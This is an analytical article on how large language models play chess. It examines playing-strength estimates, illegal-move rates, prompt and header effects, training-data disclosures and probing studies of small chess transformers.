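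It would also be informative to give the model the same absurd record twice, once with both players rated 2800 in the header and once with both rated 900. If imitation is the cause, the model should play somewhat better with the high ratings. If it has lost track of the pieces, the ratings shouldn't help. This test only works if the model pays attention to the ratings, and Carlini suspected that it didn't much, so finding no difference would prove little.

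Another approach is to ask the model for the position itself. Researchers have since built similar tests for other purposes. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), for example, trains models to predict the complete state of the game after every move. The simplest version for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would be to have it write the FEN after the real record and again after the absurd one. Models can be bad at writing FEN for reasons unrelated to tracking the pieces, but the correct board is the same after both records. If the model got it right much more often after the real record, the difference would have to come from the moves.

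One could also design records that separate the two causes. If both players move their knights out and back for ten moves, the game looks silly but the position is easy to follow. Poor play after such a record would suggest that the model was imitating the record rather than losing track of the position.

The closest thing to a direct test used a different and much smaller model. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a 50-million-parameter model only on Lichess game records. Against the lowest level of Stockfish, which he rates at roughly 1300, it won 69.6% of games from the normal starting position. When every game began with 20 random moves, it won 16.7%.

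Karvonen then tried to make the model play as if the players were strong. He averaged its internal activity over 2,000 games between strong players and over 2,000 between weak ones, then subtracted the weak average from the strong one to get what he calls a skill vector. He also derived one by another method. Adding a skill vector to the model's activity while it played raised its win rate after random openings from 16.7% to 43.2%. From the normal starting position, the rate rose only from 69.6% to 72.3%.

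The random moves had lowered the model's result by about 53 percentage points, and the skill vector recovered about half of that loss. This is hard to explain if the model had only lost track of the board, because the skill vector contains no information about where the pieces are in a particular game. Karvonen suggests that after 20 random moves the model continues the game as if the players had little skill, which is Carlini's imitation explanation.

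The other half is not necessarily confusion. Karvonen's random moves led to different positions from those in normal games, whereas Carlini compared two move sequences that reach the same position. Some of the random positions were probably bad for the model from the start, and better skill or board tracking would not turn all of them into wins. A 50-million-parameter model trained only on chess also may not behave like gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

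Later work on the same small model also suggests that it matters whose games a model is predicting. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the model further on the games of individual grandmasters, and every copy did better than the original against Stockfish's lowest level. This is weaker evidence than the skill vector, because the extra training may have taught the copies some new chess as well as a better style to imitate.

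Earlier moves don't always matter this much. *ChessArena* (2025), a benchmark for large language models, compared play with and without the move history and found that its measures changed by only 1% to 5%. Since the models could play without the history, they must have been given the position in some other form, so they didn't have to rebuild the board from the moves. The histories also came from ordinary play and weren't filled with nonsense, so the result doesn't contradict Carlini's.

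Cheap tests could settle the question for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but it is probably too late for outsiders to run them. OpenAI scheduled the model for shutdown on 28 September 2026, after which it would no longer accept requests through the company's standard interface.

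## Late 2023: measuring playing strength and illegal moves

Most of the claims on Twitter in September 2023 came from a handful of games, and the testers used different prompts and opponents. Mathieu Acher, a researcher whose own games with GPT-3 and GPT-4 had gone badly, tried to replicate the claims on a larger scale. He published the results in *Debunking the Chessboard* on 30 September, twelve days after OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

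### How Acher set up the games

Acher first listed the settings he could vary: the model, the temperature, the maximum length of the answer, the header, the colour the model plays, the opponent and the opening. Even a few values for each gave 2,880 combinations, and playing each ten times would have meant 28,800 games. OpenAI charged by the token, and he had limited himself to 100 dollars. GPT-4 was especially expensive, because its tokens cost more and a chat program sends the whole conversation again at every turn. He therefore tested a sample of the combinations, playing 878 games in all, with far more for some models than others.

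He tested four OpenAI models. Two of them, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and the older text-davinci-003, continue plain text. He gave these a PGN record with a long header that described an imaginary 2024 world championship game, won by Magnus Carlsen (rated 2885) with White against Ian Nepomniachtchi (2812). The model could add at most five or six tokens, enough for a move but not for commentary.

The other two, GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo, were chat models, and this prompt did not work well with them because they tended to explain things or return text that his program could not read as a move. He instead wrote a system message that described the model as a top grandmaster playing a serious game in PGN notation. The moves so far followed, each in its own message with its move number. In the example he prints, all the moves are user messages, including the model's own.

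The main opponent was Stockfish 16, which Acher weakened with its Skill Level option, using settings with estimated ratings from about 1300 to 2000. He had also tried requesting a particular rating, but found this error-prone because the engine's strength depended on his hardware and the time he allowed. The second opponent was a program that picks legal moves at random. It plays terribly, but its moves look nothing like those in recorded games, so a model trained on such records might respond poorly to them. In a third set of games, each game began with ten random moves before gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and Stockfish took over.

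| Model | Opponent | Games | Games with an illegal output | Points in the remaining games | Elo, remaining games only | Elo, illegal games as losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Stockfish | 439 | 70 (16%) | 142 of 369 | 1743 | 1696 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Stockfish, after random moves | 73 | 2 (3%) | not given | not rated | not rated |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Random mover | 61 | 16 (26%) | 44.5 of 45 | not rated | not rated |
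| GPT-4 | Stockfish | 94 | 30 (32%) | 4.5 of 64 | 1371 | 1305 |
| GPT-4 | Random mover | 85 | 26 (31%) | 58.5 of 59 | not rated | not rated |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Stockfish | 30 | 28 (93%) | 0 of 2 | not rated | not rated |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Random mover | 23 | 17 (74%) | 6 of 6 | not rated | not rated |
| text-davinci-003 | Stockfish | 52 | 51 (98%) | 0 of 1 | not rated | not rated |
| text-davinci-003 | Random mover | 21 | 21 (100%) | none | not rated | not rated |

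The first illegal output ended the game. GPT-4's games against Stockfish ended this way twice as often as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's, and GPT-4 was much weaker in the games it finished. The other two models could hardly finish a game. text-davinci-003 lasted 12 moves on average, and its only game without an illegal output was a 16-move loss.

### Working out the rating

gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct scored 142 points in its 369 legal games against Stockfish, or 38.48%. Acher turned this into a rating with the method FIDE uses for tournament performances. The method takes the average rating of the opponents and adds a number from a published table, which is negative for scores below 50%.

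He doesn't print the opponents' average or the number from the table, but the Elo formula gives nearly the same adjustment:

400 × log₁₀(0.3848 / 0.6152) ≈ −82

A rating of 1743 therefore implies that the average opponent was rated about 1825. If we count the 70 games with illegal moves as losses, the score is 142 out of 439, or 32.35%, and the adjustment is −128. Subtracting 128 from 1825 gives 1697, one point above his figure of 1696.

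This also shows how much the result depends on the ratings assigned to the Stockfish settings. If they played 100 points below their estimated ratings, the model's rating would be 100 points too high. Chance adds less uncertainty, about ±35 points for 439 games at this score, using the interval method described earlier. Acher estimated the model's rating at 1750, give or take 50, but said it was hard to give a precise number or even a confidence interval.

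He called this a FIDE rating and calculated that it would put the model among the top 15% of Lichess blitz players. But the number isn't on FIDE's scale, because the Stockfish settings had no FIDE ratings, only ratings estimated by people who test engines.

GPT-4 was clearly the weaker player, but its rating of 1305 is a rougher estimate. It scored only 4.5 points in 94 games, and one more win would have raised the rating by nearly 40 points.

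### What the model wrote instead of a move

gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct produced an illegal output in 16% of games, but most of these outputs were game results rather than chess moves. Of the 70 illegal outputs, 49 were "1-0", the PGN notation for a White win, and another four were "1-", apparently the same notation cut short.

The model played Black in 48 of the 49 games, and Acher had Stockfish evaluate the final positions of those 48. White had a forced checkmate in 19 and a large advantage in 25, and four were unclear. So Black was nearly always losing when the model in effect resigned. We'd expect this from a program that continues game records, because strong players usually resign before they are checkmated, and when Black resigns, the record ends with "1-0" in place of Black's next move.

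The header probably contributed too, because it gave the result as 1-0. A record that ended this way agreed with the header, but "0-1", a resignation by White, would have contradicted it. "0-1" never appears in Acher's list, although the model must have had many lost positions as White. The layout of the record may be another reason, since in the examples he prints, a record with White to move ends with the next move number, and a result doesn't normally follow a move number. Acher never tried a header with a different result, so we can't tell from his games how much the header or the layout mattered.

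Six more illegal outputs were incomplete promotions. A pawn that reaches the last row must become another piece, and SAN writes this as gxh8=Q, for example. The model wrote "gxh8=" and stopped. The limit on the length of answers may have caused this. Karvonen (2024), in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, found that OpenAI's tokenizer splits game records into tokens of only slightly more than one character, not counting spaces. At that rate, gxh8=Q needs five or six tokens, so a limit of five could cut off the Q. All the incomplete promotions on Acher's lists are captures. A promotion without a capture, such as e8=Q, is two characters shorter, and none of those went wrong. However, Acher reports that raising the limit didn't help much, though he gives no numbers.

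In five games the model began a comment, which PGN puts in curly brackets, instead of giving a move. One comment started with the code that game files use for the time left on a player's clock. Another started "(Leko-G", presumably the start of a reference to a game by the Hungarian grandmaster Peter Leko. Annotated game collections contain many such comments, so the model was again continuing the text plausibly.

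That leaves six moves that actually broke the rules of chess, in 1.4% of the 439 games. Acher describes eight such errors, but the other two seem to come from the games with random openings. In three of the eight, the model moved a pinned piece, exposing its own king to check. In three others, a piece jumped over another piece. In one of the remaining two, a pawn captured a pawn of its own colour, and in the other, a piece or pawn moved to a square it couldn't reach.

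The illegal-move rate in these games depends on what counts as illegal. The model made 23,066 moves against Stockfish, and 0.3% of its outputs were illegal. The rate is 0.09% without the "1-0" outputs, and about 0.03%, or one move in 3,800, counting only real breaches of the rules.

GPT-4 produced 30 illegal outputs against Stockfish, 0.66% of its moves. One was "Checkmate!", and nearly all the others were ordinary-looking moves that the position did not allow. This rate was about twice that of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct counting every kind of illegal output, but more than 20 times as high counting only moves that broke the rules. Twelve of the 30 were king moves. Acher doesn't say what was wrong with them, but an illegal king move is usually a move onto an attacked square, like the one that ended Harth's game with GPT-4 in March.

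### Whether to correct or penalise a malformed move

Acher decided against completing the promotions himself, though players nearly always choose a queen, and against asking the model for another move whenever it wrote "1-0". He questioned whether with these changes he would be assessing GPT or a corrected GPT.

He was not consistent about this, however. For GPT-4, he added a step that completed promotions automatically, because its illegal-move rate would otherwise have been much higher. His figure of 32% for GPT-4 includes this help, while his 16% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct does not, so the real difference between the two models is larger than the gap between these figures.

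How to treat these outputs depends on what the tester wants to find out. Someone building software on the model needs to know how often it returns something unusable for any reason, so 16% is the relevant number. For someone testing whether the model can follow a game of chess, an unfinished "gxh8=" is a very different error from moving a pinned piece, and it makes sense to complete the promotion. A "1-0" from a model playing Black is best treated as a resignation, which is a loss but not a breach of the rules.

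The rating of 1743 leaves out every game with an illegal output, which is the hardest choice to justify. Most of those games were resignations in lost positions, so leaving them out removes losses from the model's record. If we count the 53 resignations as losses and leave out only the other 17 games, the rating is about 1707. If we also assume that the model would have won all 11 games that ended in an unfinished promotion or a comment, it is about 1716. Not counting resignations, unfinished promotions and comments as illegal moves therefore reduces the share of illegal games from 16% to 1.4%, but barely changes the rating.

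Leaving out the resignations distorted Acher's results by colour. When only legal games were counted, the model seemed much stronger with Black, rated 1809 against 1725 with White. When illegal games were counted as losses, it was rated 1671 with Black and 1715 with White, which restored White's usual small advantage. The model was playing Black for 59 of the 70 illegal outputs.

Other testers continued the game after an illegal move. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), a paper about a chess model called Allie, also used gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, with Carlini's header and at temperature zero. When the model's output wasn't a legal move, which happened rarely, the program played a random legal move instead. This allows every game to finish, but a random move is often a blunder, so illegal outputs still hurt the model's results. Acher suggested asking for several answers in order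 of preference and playing the first legal one. This penalizes the model less, but the rule-checking program then helps choose the move, and the tester has to report how often the first answer was illegal because the game results won't show it.

### Temperature and the header

About 101 of the 439 games against Stockfish used a temperature of 0.8, and the rest used 0. With illegal games counted as losses, the model was rated 1742 at 0 and 1519 at 0.8. With only legal games counted, the ratings were 1789 and 1573.

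A drop of more than 200 points makes sense, because random sampling has many chances to pick a bad move in a 50-move game. Iglesias's point about weak players suggests that always taking the most likely move filters out many individual mistakes, and that a higher temperature brings some of them back.

Acher counted 41 illegal games at temperature zero and 29 at 0.8, which are about 12% and 29% of the games played at each temperature. This difference is large and unlikely to be chance. Acher thought that temperature made little difference to illegal moves because he compared the counts, but there were far fewer games at 0.8. Some of the difference may be extra resignations, because a model that plays worse reaches more lost positions. We can't tell, because he doesn't list the illegal outputs separately for each temperature.

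He also tested whether the header mattered, which Carlini had only guessed at. In 99 games at temperature zero, he used a shorter header for a fictional tournament in Rennes, with jumbled names ("MVL, Magnus" against "Ivanchuk, Ian") and ratings of 2737 and 2612. The model was rated 1752 with this header, compared with 1742 for temperature zero generally. The 10-point difference is well within the uncertainty of about ±70 points for 99 games.

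With the new header, 19% of games had an illegal output. If all 99 games were played at temperature zero, the original header's share at that temperature was about 9%. The difference seems to contradict Acher's conclusion that the header had no effect on illegal moves, but 16 of the 19 illegal outputs were "1-0", and the model may have played Black more often in these games or faced stronger opponents.

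These results give limited support to Carlini's guess. The model didn't need famous names or a world championship, but both headers described a game between grandmasters that White had won. Acher didn't try ratings of 900 or a record without a header, so his games don't show whether the model would play worse if it appeared to be continuing a game between beginners. He also tried prompts that gave the model instructions, such as telling it that it was playing a chess game, and found them less effective, but he gives no figures.

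### Opponents and openings unlike recorded games

Against the random mover, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct won 44 of its 45 legal games and drew the other by repetition. One win took two moves, because the random mover happened to play the quickest possible loss in chess (1. g4 e5 2. f4 Qh4#). All 16 illegal outputs were formatting problems: 13 were unfinished pawn promotions, which came up often because the model was winning easily, and three were the start of a comment. The model never moved a piece illegally in these games, even though its opponent's moves were nonsense.

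GPT-4 was almost as dominant when its moves were legal, winning 58 games and drawing one, but 26 of its 85 games ended in an illegal output. Eight of these outputs were a move number with no move, such as "12...". The prompt may have caused this, since every message in the conversation began with a move number and the model had only a few tokens for its answer. Acher says the illegal moves are not easy to fix. That seems right for most of the other 18, but a higher token limit or a different prompt layout might well have fixed these eight.

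The games with random openings were partly a response to a claim on Twitter that GPT models fail if a game begins with random moves. Acher reviewed the claim with Paul Calcraft, another Twitter user, and concluded that the original experiments could not be reproduced. In his own 73 games, the model made only two illegal moves. He gave no rating for these games because ten random moves often left one side clearly winning.

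These results bear on why the model did badly on Carlini's puzzles with absurd move sequences. If it had lost track of the pieces, we'd expect strange openings to produce many more illegal moves. After ten random opening moves, the model played illegal moves in two of 73 games (2.7%), against 1.4% for real breaches of the rules in normal games, and the numbers are too small to tell whether that is an increase. The model evidently followed the board well enough to keep playing legally. This makes it somewhat more likely that it did badly on the puzzles because it was imitating weak players, but Carlini's sequences were stranger than ten random moves.

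### Karvonen's matches

A user quoted in Slatton's thread reported a second set of results for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, from 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4. This user was very probably Adam Karvonen, who went on to train the small chess model described above. A LessWrong link post, *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight*, credits Karvonen with a code repository for testing language models at chess, in which GPT-4 played gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

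According to the message, 99.7% of the model's 8,000 moves were legal and the longest game went to 147 moves. Acher also found that 0.3% of moves were illegal, and his longest game lasted 174 moves. The ratings agree as well, at about 1800 in the message and 1750 ± 50 in Acher's test. If each of the roughly 24 illegal moves in the message's test had ended a game, that would be 13% of the 180 games, close to Acher's 16%. But it is unclear from the message whether "1-0" counted as an illegal move, so the two testers may have been counting different things.

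According to the link post, many of GPT-4's losses to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in Karvonen's matches happened because GPT-4 proposed an illegal move. The two models played each other directly, so comparing them did not require an estimate of Stockfish's strength. But the results do not show that GPT-4 was the weaker player in the positions it reached, because illegal moves ended some of the games before play could decide them.

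Both testers relied on estimated strengths for weakened versions of Stockfish, so their agreement about the rating is less impressive than it looks. Karvonen later examined how reliable these estimates are. The official estimate for Skill Level 0 of Stockfish 16 is 1,320, based on games in which, he says, the engine had 120 seconds per move. Most people who test language models give it a small fraction of that. He had level 0 play 1,000 games as White with 0.1 seconds per move against the same level with 0.1, 1 and 10 seconds. White won 51%, 45% and 45% of them, respectively, so extra time hardly helps at this level, and he concluded that 1,300 was a reasonable figure.

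Time matters more at the higher levels. In comments on LessWrong, karvonenadam reported matches of 5,000 games at 0.01 seconds per move. Level 2 won 81.2% of its games against level 0, which implies a gap of 250 to 300 rating points, close to the official gap of about 300. Level 15 won only 65.5% against level 9, which implies a gap of about 100 points, though the official gap is also about 300. So a tester who gives a strong setting very little time but uses its official rating will probably overrate both that setting and any model that scores points against it. Acher set a fixed search depth of 20 instead of a short time limit, so this problem may not affect his games. But his average opponent was rated about 1825, well above the levels at which Karvonen found the official ratings fairly reliable.

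### Whether chat training was to blame

Acher concluded that his games were the "first solid evidence" that training for chat makes a GPT model worse at a well-defined problem. Slatton had already blamed chat tuning, but with much less data. Acher's games show that both chat models played far worse than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but we can't attribute this to chat tuning without ruling out the other differences between the models.

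text-davinci-003 is a problem for the simplest version of the claim. It was a completion model, not a chat model, and it received the same kind of record as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but it made an illegal move in 72 of 73 games. A plain game record and the absence of chat tuning are evidently not enough for good chess. The chat models also differed greatly from each other. GPT-4 got through about two-thirds of its games against Stockfish without an illegal move, and gpt-3.5-turbo got through two out of 30, although both had chat tuning and the same style of prompt. Whatever chat tuning did, the underlying models mattered a great deal.

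The best evidence for Acher's view is the comparison between gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and gpt-3.5-turbo. Their names suggest that they are closely related, and if OpenAI built both from the same base model, differences in size and original training data can't explain why they played differently. But OpenAI hadn't said how they were related, and their prompts also differed. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct continued a game record, while gpt-3.5-turbo received a series of separate messages, with its own moves attributed to the user.

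This prompt probably made gpt-3.5-turbo look worse than it was. Against Stockfish and the random mover together, it made an illegal move in 45 of 53 games (85%). In 19 chess.com games from earlier in 2023, GPT-3.5 received the full list of moves on every turn and lost only six, so at most six (32%) can have ended in an illegal move. The opponents differed, and the model version may have too, but the gap is hard to explain without the prompt.

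Acher thought that a better system message might help GPT-4, that OpenAI might have trained it on different chess games, and that a different temperature might improve its play, though a few games at 0.8 were inconclusive. He still thought that fine-tuning for chat was the main reason the chat models played worse than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. It may have contributed, but his games can't show how much, because he didn't compare two models that differed only in their tuning, or give any chat model the same text as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

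Outsiders couldn't make that last comparison because GPT-4 had no completion interface, and *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* left the model out for the same reason. Only OpenAI knew how much chess was in each model's training data, and a difference in that amount could produce the same results even if chat tuning did no harm.

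## December 2023 to 2024: training data and whether models track the board

In December 2023 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's pretraining data, the text it learned from as a base model, included chess games in PGN, and that it had kept only games by players rated 1800 or higher. The disclosure appears in an appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which describes experiments on how well a strong model can learn a task from the unreliable answers of a weaker one. Chess puzzles were one of the tasks, and the appendix explains how the researchers prepared them.

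### What the disclosure explains

The researchers turned each puzzle into the list of moves that led to it, following the format of the pretraining data, and asked only for the first move of the solution. The two prompts they print have no header, and they repeat the move number before Black's move. In this style the opening from the first section would read:

```
1. e4 1... e5 2. Nf3 2...
```

The researchers don't give the number of games or say which organisation's ratings they used for the cut-off. They do point out that the records contain the moves people played, which need not be the best ones, whereas solving a puzzle requires the best move. Even so, the base models of the GPT-4 family solved enough puzzles without further training to make a strong baseline, and the larger models solved more. Some large models did worse after the researchers trained them on the answers of a much weaker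 model. Further training can therefore damage a base model's chess, at least when it consists of bad chess answers. This doesn't show that chat tuning, a different kind of training, does the same.

The disclosure matters most for GPT-4, because Acher's games didn't rule out that it played badly because it had been trained on hardly any chess. OpenAI had trained it on selected games by fairly good players, and it still produced an illegal output in 32% of its games against Stockfish. It may have been trained on fewer games than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but a simple lack of game records can't explain its failure.

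The appendix is about GPT-4, so we can only infer what gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was trained on. On LessWrong, karvonenadam wrote that, given how well the model played, he was "guessing" that its data included a similar collection. This seems likely, since a company that had prepared such a collection for one model could easily reuse it. But he based the guess on the model's good play, so it isn't independent evidence of what caused that play.

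Differences in training data could also explain why text-davinci-003, which continued the same kind of game record, produced an illegal output in 72 of 73 games. OpenAI might have added the chess collection after training that model, but it has not published the dates.

Models from other companies fit the same pattern. In November 2024, Willison observed in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* that no model from outside OpenAI had shown any talent for chess, and he thought the disclosure explained why. By then the blogger Dynomight had tested 13 models against Stockfish's lowest setting. Rauno's *rauno s shortform* reports that Dynomight found a much smaller gap between base and chat models in other companies' families than in OpenAI's. One possible explanation is that those companies trained on few game records, so their base models had little chess skill for chat tuning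 to damage. However, anyone can download the Lichess games, and we don't know how many of them other companies used.

### Remembered games

Even if gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was trained on a large collection of games, we still need to know what it learned from them. The simplest possibility is that it memorised games and repeated them. This probably helps in the first few moves, since popular openings appear in a very large number of game records.

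Chess games stop matching earlier ones very quickly. Karvonen compared 100 random games played by his small chess model with the 16 million games in its training data. By the tenth move of each side, none of the 100 matched any game in that data. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) found a similar result for positions in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took training positions from 10 million Lichess games and test positions from 1,000 other games. Only 14.7% of the test positions also occurred in the training set, mostly from very early in the game.

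gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played legal games of up to 174 moves, far beyond the point where it could have been copying. Acher's random openings took it out of known games almost at once, and it still produced only two illegal outputs in 73 games.

Against Stockfish, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct broke the rules only about once in 3,800 moves. To play that accurately deep into unfamiliar games, it must have been using information about where the pieces were. A model that only remembered common patterns of moves, such as Bb5 often following Nc6, would write plausible moves, but more and more of them would be illegal as the game went on. GPT-3.5 played roughly this way in many of the early chat games.

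### A hidden chess engine

Some people suspected that OpenAI's servers recognised chess records and passed them to an ordinary chess engine. The idea came up on the discussion site Hacker News after Dynomight's tests in November 2024. One commenter in the thread *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess* wrote that this "would be a scandal if true".

Outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's servers, but the mistakes described earlier are strong evidence that OpenAI wasn't using a chess engine. An engine doesn't move pinned pieces, leave the Q off a promotion or begin a comment about Peter Leko. It wouldn't answer the Bongcloud by moving its own king out, or suggest an illegal move on move 2 of Fischer Random. Carlini's absurd move sequences wouldn't have affected an engine's play either, because they led to the same positions as the real games.

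Acher's model lost more than 200 rating points when he raised the temperature from 0 to 0.8. Changing the temperature would not normally affect moves that came from an engine.

If the moves came from an engine, someone at OpenAI would also have had to weaken it enormously. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Stockfish's rating on the CCRL list as 3652 in April 2026. Acher's estimate is 1750, though the two ratings aren't directly comparable.

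It is more plausible that OpenAI gave the model some extra training on chess records before releasing it than that it used an engine for some moves and the language model for the rest. The engine explanation could fit almost any mistake, but nothing in the games requires it. Extra training is another version of the training-data explanation, and from outside, the result would look the same as a model that had seen many games in pretraining.

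The suspicion arose partly because people were surprised that a language model could play at all. Karvonen's small model is good evidence that no engine is needed, and researchers can examine its internals, which they can't do with OpenAI's models.

### Reading the board out of a small model

Karvonen built on research into the board game Othello. Researchers had trained a language model on the moves of randomly generated Othello games and recovered the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. The same methods worked badly on a model trained on 132,921 games between people. Karvonen suspected that 132,921 games were too few, so he used 16 million chess games from Lichess, about 120 times as many.

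He trained two models, with 8 and 16 layers (successive stages of computation). Both processed PGN one character at a time, using the 32 characters needed to write games, and were trained only to predict the next character. They began with random parameters, and he gave them no information about the board or the rules. The larger model took 38 hours to train on four gaming graphics cards.

The larger model scored 64% against Stockfish's lowest level, which is rated about 1300. Under the Elo formula, that is a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.64/0.36) ≈ 100 points, which puts the model at about 1400.

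To find out whether the models represented the position, Karvonen used linear probes. While a model processes a character, each layer produces a list of 512 numbers, its activations. For one square and one layer, a probe multiplies these numbers by a table of weights and converts the results into probabilities for 13 possibilities: the square is empty, or it holds one of the six kinds of piece belonging to the player to move or to the opponent. In symbols,

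P = softmax(A · W)

where A is the list of 512 activations, W is the 512 × 13 table of weights, and softmax is a function that turns any list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Karvonen fitted the weights on 10,000 games that the models had not seen in training, and tested the probes on another 10,000.

A probe this simple can't compute a chess position from the moves, so if it predicts the position accurately, the model must already have done nearly all of that computation. As a control, Karvonen also fitted probes to untrained models with random parameters.

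He fitted a similar probe to classify, between moves 25 and 35, whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050.

| | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 25 million | 50 million |
| Legal moves | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Score against Stockfish level 0 | 46% | 64% |
| Squares the probe read correctly | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Squares read correctly, untrained model | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| Player strength classified correctly | 88.6% | 90.5% |
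| Strength classified correctly, untrained model | 70.2% | 69.3% |

The untrained models do quite well because many squares are usually empty or usually hold the same piece, so a probe can often guess right. The trained models do far better, though getting 99.6% of the 64 squares right still means about one wrong square in every four positions. Some of these errors may come from the probe rather than the model.

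The probe results show that the activations contain information about the position, but the model might not use it. Karvonen tested this by editing the activations. He found a piece the model was about to move, such as a white pawn on c2. He then subtracted the probe's pattern for a friendly pawn on c2 from the activations, leaving the game record unchanged. He drew five moves from the edited model and checked whether they were legal on a board without the pawn.

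He ran this test on 5,000 positions. Without the edit, only about 40% of the larger model's moves were legal on the board with the piece removed, mostly because the model kept moving the missing piece. With the edit, 92% were legal. The smaller model improved from 41% to 90.4%. In one example, a white queen on d3 could move to c2, where the game record still had a pawn.

This is strong evidence that these models choose their moves partly by using an internal representation of the board. However, the edits were crude. Erasing the c2 pawn also made other pawns harder for the probe to distinguish, and 8% of the moves were still illegal on the altered board.

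Karvonen also weakened the models by subtracting the skill vector he had added to improve their play after random openings. The larger model's score from the normal starting position fell from 69.6% to 11.9%. (These games used a different limit on Stockfish's search from the match in the table.) He kept the edits small enough that more than 98% of moves remained legal, even though play became much worse.

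He then ran the probe for playing strength on 4,000 games that began with random moves, and it classified 99.4% of them as games between weak players. This supports his suggestion that the model plays badly after a strange opening because it predicts that weak moves will follow. The result isn't conclusive, because he had fitted the probe only to real games and its output may not mean much for very unusual ones.

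### When the board and the moves come apart

Frisoni and colleagues later retested Karvonen's larger model under a rule that a single illegal move loses the game, and it scored 54.1% against Stockfish's lowest level. Their own versions, trained further on grandmasters' games, got through only about 78% to 87% of games without an illegal move. When the researchers blocked illegal moves, the average score of the five best versions rose from 64.1% to 77.1%.

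Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*, tried to make chess models play illegal moves. They trained 24 models of 86 million parameters each on six sets of games, two of which Karvonen had used. On ordinary test games, the models trained on the largest sets made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time.

In the strongest attack, the attacker played White and always chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. Against a model trained on 16 million Lichess games with ordinary next-token prediction, this made the model play an illegal move in just under 40% of games that began with ten moves from a real game. The rate was 66.7% when each side first made ten random moves, and 86.4% when each side first made 30 random moves.

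Random starts led to more illegal moves even when the opponent played random legal moves. The model made an illegal move in 10.7% of games that began normally, 24.4% after ten random moves by each side and 49.5% after 30. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the model had not learned the general rules of chess and seemed reliable mainly because it steered games towards familiar positions.

*Chess-World-Model* supports the same conclusion with models trained directly to predict the position. Accuracy on games between people largely levelled off at about 18 million parameters, but on random legal games of the same length, different types of model still differed clearly in accuracy at about 40 million. Testing a model on normal games can therefore hide weaknesses in how it tracks the board.

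Balogh and Jelasity also disagree with Karvonen about probes. They fitted linear probes to their models and found that the probes used information almost unrelated to what the models used to predict the next token. Another of their attacks tried to make the probe decode the position incorrectly. When this attack forced an illegal move from the Lichess model, the move was legal on the decoded board only about 19% of the time. In the other cases, the decoded board was accurate enough to show that the move was illegal, but the model played it anyway.

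I don't think this refutes Karvonen's result, because the two studies looked at different parts of the model.

 

Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, where the model is about to produce its next token and may have little need for the board. Karvonen's probes were most accurate around layer 12 of 16 in his larger model and layer 6 of 8 in the smaller one. When he edited a single layer of the smaller model, the edits also worked best in the middle, where 85.5% of moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 7.7% for the first layer and 42.5% for the last.

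Still, their result makes an illegal move weaker evidence that a model has lost track of the pieces, because the model may represent the position correctly and choose an illegal move anyway.

The errors of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct fit an imperfect board representation better than the other two explanations. Most of the real illegal moves that Acher found were moves by pinned pieces or jumps over other pieces. These kinds of error also declined most slowly when Toshniwal and colleagues trained their model on more games.

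### Training on an engine's judgements

Karvonen's models learned from people's moves and reached a rating of about 1400. Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind show how much further a similar kind of network can go with better training data, in a paper first released as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*.

"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" used 10 million Lichess games only as a source of positions. For each position, Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move and estimated the player's chance of winning after it, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, received a position in FEN and one possible move, and learned to predict Stockfish's estimate. To play, a program runs the network on each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. The network therefore never has to work out the position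 from a game record, and the program can't make an illegal move.

The network reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. The researchers suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, that the two groups rarely play each other, and that programs exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more effectively. In overwhelmingly won positions, the network sometimes played aimlessly instead of finishing the game, so the researchers let Stockfish choose among its best moves.

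They also tested gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct with a full game record, following Carlini. It was rated 1755 against programs on Lichess, so the fair comparison is with 2299, a gap of 544 points. On 10,000 puzzles it found the complete solution 66.5% of the time, against 95.4% for their largest network. It did better on the puzzles than the part of AlphaZero that proposes moves, used without search, which solved 56.1%. (AlphaZero is DeepMind's chess program of 2017, which learned by playing against itself.)

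Other networks that play without search have become stronger still. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor to AlphaZero. The network learned from self-play and takes the 64 squares as its input. It won all five games against a person rated over 2100, but five wins at that level can't establish grandmaster strength.

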